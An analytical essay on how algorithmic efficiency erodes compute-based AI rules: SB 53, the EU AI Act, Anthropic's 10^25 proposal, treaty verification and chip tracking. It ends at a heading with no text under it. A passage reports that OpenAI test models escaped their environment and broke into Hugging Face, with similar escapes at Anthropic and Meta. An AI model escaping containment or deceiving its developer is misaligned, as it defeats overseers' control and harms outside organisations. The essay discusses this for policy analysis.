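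Even the lower figure is more than enough for a home computer, because training on the gaming card requires a fall of only 4.6 orders of magnitude. The upper figure is hard to take literally. Twelve orders of magnitude below a human lifetime is 10^12 FLOP, which the card performs in about a hundredth of a second. Training a billion-parameter network on just 200 tokens would take more than that. Some of the gains may appear only in large runs, so the range is not a reliable forecast of the smallest possible run.

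The estimates are little more than informed guesses, and Davidson and colleagues describe theirs as a rough research note. A reader of the related paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected to its claim that better data could make learning "at least 3x and plausibly 300x" more efficient, and asked why the upper figure should not be three thousand or three million. The author agreed that the limits were especially speculative and said they came from asking people for their guesses.

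### Whether automated research would run short of compute

If AI takes over AI research, algorithms might approach those limits much faster than past rates imply. In the standard model, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r, where r is the returns to research. Consider the case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency gains let proportionally more AI researchers run on them. If r is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 3.4 times as long as the first, though physical limits would stop the process at some point. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down.

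Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. Ho points out that they assume algorithms improve 3× a year, and says that assuming 10× would raise them several-fold. By the definition above, r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so assuming 10× should roughly double the estimates, which would still put many of them above 1.

Ho objects that the model leaves out training compute. If much of the past gain came from running a few scale-dependent methods with ever more compute, the estimates credit researchers with progress that the chips made possible. That source of progress would end if the stock of chips were fixed.

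Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Small-scale tests can also understate an idea's value. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that weren't short of memory, and its value became clear only as models grew.

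Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. This answers the objection when small tests are informative, but it helps less when researchers must test a method at full size, because a full-size run uses the whole cluster however efficient the method is.

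Better data may get around the shortage. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in training data just by trying different datasets and measuring the results. One objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

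Ho leans towards thinking that the shortage of compute will be a strong constraint, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of progress in one year. That would cut the compute needed to match today's frontier models from 10^26 to 10^21 FLOP, less than half of what one gaming card can do in a year. The card's owner might not be able to use the new methods, however, because a laboratory would probably discover them on a large cluster, where scale-dependent methods show the largest gains, and would have good reason to keep them secret.

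## Compute thresholds in law

Governments began attaching legal duties to training compute in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Developers had to tell the US government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since used the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

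| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequences | report training plans, security and test results | the Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it | the European Commission |
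| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework | the state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | similar to SB 53 | the state legislature |

Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

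Compute thresholds can differ in their legal effect. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. SB 53 has no such flexibility. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

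The laws also depart from Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining compute. SB 53 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A recital in the EU Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. These additions could decide whether the EU presumption applies to DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose pretraining fell about 3% short of 10^25 FLOP. If post-training added 5%, as it did to V3's cost when DeepSeek built R1, the total would exceed the threshold.

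None of these laws has a formula for updating its threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but doesn't say when or by how much. The California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. All three favour a compute threshold over a test of the finished model.

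Verification of compute use is still mostly theoretical. Heim and Koessler list verifiability among the advantages of compute, because a cloud provider could confirm how much a customer had used. But Ansari finds that the American and European rules relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical check.

### What 10^26 FLOP will mean in three years

If algorithms improve 6× a year, the central estimate in Ho and colleagues' study of 38 benchmarks, efficiency improves by a factor of 6³ = 216 over three years. A developer who stays just below 10^26 FLOP could then train a model that would take about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods.

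To keep covering the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold would have to fall to

10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

A run of that size needs about 134 H100s for 100 days. The result changes a lot with the assumed rate:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute today's methods would need to match a 10^26 FLOP model in three years | Threshold that would keep pace | Cost of a run at that threshold, at $2 per H100-hour |
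|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | $34 million |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.1 million |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $640,000 |
| 10× | 10^29 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 |

A legislature could write into law a threshold that falls each year, but it would have to choose the rate. If efficiency improves 10× a year rather than 3×, the right threshold after three years is about 37 times lower. Some improvements help small training runs less than large ones, so the threshold might not need to fall as far as the table implies.

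A threshold lowered to keep pace with algorithmic efficiency would also cover many harmless models. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM in 2022, more than five times the 4.6 × 10^23 in the example, but PaLM is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Developers with the best methods could stay below the threshold and still train stronger models than developers who cross it using old or wasteful methods.

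The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from October 2023, just over three years ago. If algorithmic progress has averaged 6× a year since then, training a model that falls just below the threshold today would have taken more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP with the methods of October 2023.

### Moving the threshold up or down

Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, since dangerous models will need less compute. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which bring more small developers above any fixed threshold and make oversight more expensive, and evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI.

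SB 53's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call for legislation that follows the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This works while only the largest companies can train dangerous models. Once smaller companies can afford to train them too, a legislature has to decide what the threshold is for. It can raise the threshold as the leading companies' training runs grow if it wants early warning of new dangers, but it has to lower the threshold as the compute needed falls if it wants to cover every model capable of a particular harm. In the second case, the law eventually applies to university groups and hobbyists.

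Some proposed reforms call for higher thresholds and others for lower ones. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. In the United States, Anthropic recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to alert the government to potentially risky models and to make developers spend enough on understanding them. Tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs, so compute doesn't have to measure danger accurately. A law can require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

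Under this scheme, including a harmless model leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because it never undergoes the tests that would reveal the danger. The argument for a first filter is therefore strongest when the threshold is low and the initial duties are light, and weaker when the threshold is high enough for efficient developers to stay below it.

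Heim and Koessler also expected algorithmic progress to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. That is also the time between Governor Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September 2025 and the deadline for the first recommendations on its definitions, and the legislature would then need more time to act on them.

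Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who led Cohere's research lab at the time, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to be a poor guide to risk. Better data, fine-tuning and extra reasoning at inference can all improve a model with little or no change in its pretraining compute. In one of Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model released a year earlier, in 2023, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. By the usual formula, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the Llama model took 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as much.

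Hooker recommended that governments combine compute with other evidence of risk and replace static thresholds with ones that move, for example by covering a set percentile of the models released each year. A percentile would keep the law focused on the largest runs without requiring anyone to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. But it wouldn't keep covering models with a known dangerous capability once smaller runs could produce them. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them, because that would depend partly on what their competitors released.

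Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose. The Falcon comparison doesn't refute their position, since a first filter can be useful even if some weak models exceed the threshold. Hooker's warning that fixed numbers would go out of date has proved better supported. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including post-training, so SB 53's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to them, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

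The law firm Orrick's 2025 guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, had warned of the opposite problem, that more models could cross 10^26 FLOP over time and bring more developers under the law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supported the law's limited reach but said the law's value would depend on whether California kept its definition of "frontier" up to date.

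### SB 53 in practice and the Hugging Face incident

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence supporting those practices. Government bodies then check what the companies say. The report treats which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing the law. It also says California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

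In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

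Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold, but OpenAI has not published the two models' training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether they were below it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close a different gap by extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. According to Constantin, no major AI laboratory had previously called for changes to the law, which OpenAI had opposed before it passed.

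SB 53's definition of a critical incident may have mattered more than either explanation suggests. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if the deception demonstrably increases the risk of catastrophe. If a model stole data but hurt nobody, the theft could go unreported whatever the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold would therefore not have guaranteed a report, and neither would OpenAI's amendment if the two models were below 10^26 FLOP.

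In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, California could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Standards for all companies would cover models trained with less compute than the threshold, but they would also apply to the small developers that SB 53 was meant to spare.

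### The argument over 10^25

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for federal rules in June 2026. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's for spelling out how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to define and measure thresholds. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, gave specific numbers. A developer would have to meet two conditions:

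- It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these conditions at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP offsets about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves 3× a year, or 15 months if it improves 6× a year. The lower threshold may already be too high to cover the best open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks with roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so Anthropic's compute condition would not cover it.

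In October a draft bill based on the framework circulated in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that safety rules would give the established laboratories an advantage, because large companies can absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

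Sacks has a point if compute is the only test. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour. If FLOP per dollar keeps improving 30% a year, it will cost about $6 million in three years, which many startups could afford. But the June framework covers a company only if it also meets the revenue or spending condition. Anthropic told reporters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. If the bill keeps that condition, a startup could train above 10^25 FLOP for years without being covered. The law would still cover more companies as the industry grew, because the framework adjusts its revenue figure only for inflation.

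EconoTimes also puts the training compute of leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That may be true of some models, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth as much, so their training compute is much closer to the threshold than the comparison suggests.

The draft's consequences for a covered developer are fairly limited. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), registered independent evaluators would test the models and report severe risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge, and only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Compute helps decide which developers face testing, and the test results decide whether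 a model is too dangerous to release, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Each alternative covers some of the models that a compute threshold misses, but has gaps of its own:

| What brings a model under the law | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | large runs, before they begin | efficient and distilled models |
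| Results of capability tests | dangerous models, however little compute they took | models nobody has tested, and abilities the tests fail to reveal |
| The developer's revenue or spending | all models from large companies | small developers and new entrants |
| Number of users | widely used models | models in private use, and all models before release |
| Compute and developer size, both required | large runs by large companies | anything that either test misses |
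| Compute, or designation by a regulator | large runs, plus smaller models the regulator knows about | small models that nobody has reported |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. A voluntary federal scheme from 2026 already takes this approach, and according to the Center for American Progress (2026), it covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most advanced models. But a definition that moves with the frontier would stop covering a dangerous model once the leading models were far enough ahead, even though the model could still do as much harm as before. Capability tests also can't be run until a model has been trained, and testers who stop too soon may miss what it can do.

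A threshold based on company size works better than a compute threshold for the leading laboratories. It could cover every model from Anthropic or OpenAI, including those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, without anyone estimating how efficient their methods are. But it works poorly against the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a small company or criminal group with a few hundred chips would fall below any reasonable revenue limit.

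The reach of a combined test depends heavily on whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. SB 53's heaviest duties and Anthropic's proposal apply only when a model uses high compute and its developer is large. This protects startups, but a large company can avoid the rules by training efficiently, and a small one can use as much compute as it can afford without being covered. If either condition were enough, the law would cover both cases. The EU's rule comes closest to this because the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, though it must first find out that such a model exists and is dangerous.

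Adding a cost test would weaken a compute threshold over time. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A state agency could have changed the compute figure starting in 2027. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the dollar amounts would have risen with inflation. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If FLOP per dollar improves 30% a year, that cost would fall below $100 million in about 15 months. After that, developers could use increasing amounts of compute without meeting the cost condition, even as better algorithms got more capability out of each FLOP.

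The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the same price per FLOP, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a fifth of that, so a distilled model of its size would not have been covered. Enforcing the rule would also have required proof that a developer had used a particular teacher model, and developers seldom disclose which one they used.

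Heim and Koessler favour combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. They also consider effective compute, but find it much harder to measure. Of these options, only raw compute and company size are easy to establish before training, and neither identifies a small developer with unusually good methods.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that modest state bills, which mostly reflect what companies already do, have become law while stricter ones have failed. Congress is now considering stricter federal rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The FRONTIER Act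 would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, so the government could restrict compute without setting a single permanent threshold. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, it would fall about 15-fold before then.

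## Detecting prohibited training as it needs fewer chips

California and the EU rely on developers to report their own training compute. A treaty between rival states can't work that way, because each government would want proof that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors can't see FLOP, but they can look for the chips that perform them, the electricity those chips draw and the people who run them. As algorithms improve, a prohibited run needs less of all three.

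### What a training run leaves to see

The table below converts training compute into chips and power for a 100-day run on H100s at 40% utilisation. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The ratings show how well each method would let one country check on another. They come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. The treaty gives ratings for clusters of several sizes, and the table uses those for the nearest size.

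| Training run | H100s | Power | Satellite images | Power supply | Chip sales records | Inspections | Informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | weak | none | strong | strong | strong |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | none | none | strong | strong | strong |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 0.04 MW | none | none | strong | weak | strong |

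As training needs fewer chips, the signs visible from a distance disappear first. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature, while a cluster of 29 chips draws about as much power as a few dozen homes. Even when power use is conspicuous, power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy scientific computing, as Ansari points out. Ansari also notes that no published study has estimated how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

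Sales records stay useful for longer because they track the chips rather than the building. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, mainly because so few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

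Chips that companies have already sold are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

The strong rating for informants at the bottom of the table seems optimistic. A project with 29,000 chips employs builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk, but a handful of people could run 29 chips. Scher and colleagues themselves rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful for helping a government find clusters of any size in its own country.

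Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a weakness in one wouldn't undermine the others.

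However, Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for thousands of chips running for several months, or about 10^25 FLOP or more. They stopped there partly because covering smaller training runs would intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also take more precise methods, since random samples and approximate measurements can't easily distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

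The technical layers also need years of work. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a run that needs 2,900 chips today would need seven after five and a half years, and less than one after eight. By the time the meters are widespread, prohibited training could therefore no longer need the clusters they were meant to monitor.

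### A treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
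|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | no permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | banned |

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, without monitoring. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At 40% utilisation they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach the banned level. (Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and higher utilisation, which gives about a week and two years.)

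Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities. Each government would submit a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days after that. Moving chips would require approval and two weeks' notice. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any whose use nobody could verify. If the United States and China agreed that a site looked suspicious, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

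Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few very large facilities, so authorities would quickly be monitoring most of the compute. Finding every cluster of more than 16 chips would take two years.

Algorithms could keep improving during those two years. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, a result that takes 290 chips today would take 32 after two years, which is still above the 16-chip limit. At 10× a year, it would take three, which is below the limit. The treaty's numbers are therefore consistent with a fall of 3× a year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume, but not with the faster rates. A month after they published the draft, Aaron Scher's own analysis of released models gave a median of 16× a year.

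The treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP because that is a little below the compute used for leading open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which leaves some room for better algorithms. That room now looks small. GLM-5.2, trained with roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, developers could train an equal model within the limit less than two years later. At 10× a year, they could do so ten months later.

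The draft also assumes that people can safely keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this was reasonable in August 2025, when models didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI for much of their research. If an existing model is dangerous, governments have to control inference as well as training, and a few chips are enough to run a model that took tens of thousands to train.

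### Why lost ground is hard to recover

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, examines in *The Closing Window* how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a treaty. Algorithmic progress lets developers train dangerous models in monitored data centres without exceeding the compute limit. Governments can correct this by lowering the limit. But algorithmic progress also makes dangerous training possible on clusters that nobody monitors, where a lower limit doesn't help unless inspectors can also find smaller clusters.

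Both kinds of damage get worse if governments lose track of chips, because each improvement in efficiency makes the missing chips more dangerous.

Barnett sorts the ways a treaty could become unworkable by how easily governments could undo them. A state's refusal to accept inspections is reversible. Losing track of existing chips and a failure of research restrictions are both difficult to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to reverse, as are the creation and release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The rating for algorithmic progress makes sense because a government can't retrieve an idea that thousands of people have read the way it can seize a chip.

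Nobody knows how much progress would be too much, so Barnett recommends acting before there are clear signs of danger. Governments could start by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and encouraging small users to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. These steps would let AI development continue while making a later halt easier. But training methods would keep improving, so these steps can't prevent the loss that Barnett considers hardest to reverse.

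### Lowering the limit every year

The most direct response is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. In a 2023 article for *Time*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the compute anyone could use for training, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The ceiling would fall over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. This would keep the ban covering the same capability, however developers reach it, without requiring anyone to decide which research is dangerous.

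The cost is that inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^24 FLOP and keeps pace with algorithmic progress:

| Years from the start | Ceiling if compute needed falls 3× a year | H100s for 100 days | Ceiling if it falls 10× a year | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 10^24 FLOP | 290 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 96 | 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
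| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 10^22 FLOP | 3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 11 | 10^21 FLOP | less than 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 | 10^19 FLOP | less than 1 |

In either case, the ceiling soon covers clusters that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Inspectors would have to look for these clusters in universities, small companies and eventually homes. As with domestic thresholds, the ceiling would also ban more and more harmless work. Lowering the ceiling can extend a halt by a few years, but it can't sustain one for decades unless something also slows algorithmic progress.

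### Restricting research on efficiency

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, although they say they aren't excited about it. AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. Steady progress would at least give governments some warning, but a single invention can bring a large gain at once, as the transformer did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach quite unlike deep learning that needs far less compute.

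The draft restricts work on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. Each country would have an agency to explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

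Parts of this have precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default. In 1994, governments set up a centre that kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

The best argument for research restrictions is that even imperfect ones could provide a lot of extra time. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would be achievable in 100 days on 16 chips in 2.6 years. If restrictions slowed progress to 1.6× a year, it would take about six years to reach that point. The number of people to watch may also be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred may be critical to frontier development.

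But many more people could make smaller contributions. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Some useful work needs very little hardware. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun made training 35 times faster using eight H100s for each run, half the number the treaty would leave unmonitored. Their models were tiny, and the improvements that matter most for large models would be harder to find this way. Still, a ban would have to cover hobbyists to stop all such progress. Barnett adds that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

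Research restrictions are also hard to verify between states. A government that won't admit foreign inspectors to a military data centre may not let them into a secret laboratory either. Even if a government has neither, its rivals would want proof that they don't exist.

### Plan A: publish the methods and watch the chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a different approach to secrecy. Its *AI 2040* introduces "Plan A", a scenario the group recommends, in which the United States and China intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries the time they need to become confident that their systems are safe.

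The two governments would first find the chips, then move them to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that they could track down 98.5% of the chips using the size of data centres and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. For every ten million H100s in the world, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

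Companies would still train new models inside the research data centres, but almost all their algorithms, code and experiments would be public. The trained models and much of the data would stay locked inside. The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that this openness would lead to better rules. Today, the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies a government would regulate. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could check claims that a model was safe. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their competitors would get any discovery immediately.

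The obvious objection is that secret projects would get the discoveries too. The plan's supporters guess that roughly 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% if auditors published only filtered reports, and 14% if researchers had to live on site without outside contact. The difference between full transparency and filtered reports is fairly small because people can memorise many algorithms. Large datasets are harder to carry away, so if data accounts for much of the recent progress, governments may be able to contain more of that progress.

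Plan A expects leaks, so it would also have governments limit new algorithmic progress. It is therefore less of an alternative to research restrictions than it first appears. Someone in a discussion of *AI 2040* worried that if AI researchers could still communicate freely, they might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on giant clusters wouldn't be enough. The plan avoids this only if its limits on research succeed.

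A reply in *Additional Research for Plan A* gives the main defence, which is that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't. The monitored projects would deliberately add compute, so they could stay ahead while everyone used the same methods. The project's median estimate was that a secret project would have 1.5 million H100s' worth of chips, before accounting for the chance of detection. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, fifty times the 10^26 used here for today's frontier.

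Plan A therefore relies on secret projects being weaker than the monitored ones, not on their being unable to train a dangerous model. That may be enough if the main fear is that a cheating state will gain a decisive advantage, but it is much less reassuring if the danger is an engineered pandemic. A model that can help someone cause a pandemic doesn't become safer when a better model exists elsewhere.

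The politics would be difficult as well. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* concedes that leading companies and much of the US government would probably dislike it, because it would reveal the secrets behind their lead to rivals. Companies might also avoid safety tests that could embarrass them publicly.

### Using the time to build defences

Every form of detection gets harder as training needs fewer chips, so some researchers would use the leaders' head start to prepare for the spread of dangerous models. Better software security and faster vaccine production would help whether an attacker's model was trained in a secret data centre or at home, and would keep working after compute limits had failed. Defences and a treaty also complement each other, because a treaty that halted training could turn a lead of a few months into several years of preparation.

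Scher and colleagues support such work but doubt that it can replace a halt. They suggest that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour attackers. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could do great harm before anyone fixed the vulnerable systems. Superintelligence might also create kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

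That last judgement depends on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence. Defence looks more useful against the dangers that governments can already identify. The time needed to build defences differs greatly between fields, so a few extra years of detection are much more valuable for biology than for software.

### What the Claude disclosure changes

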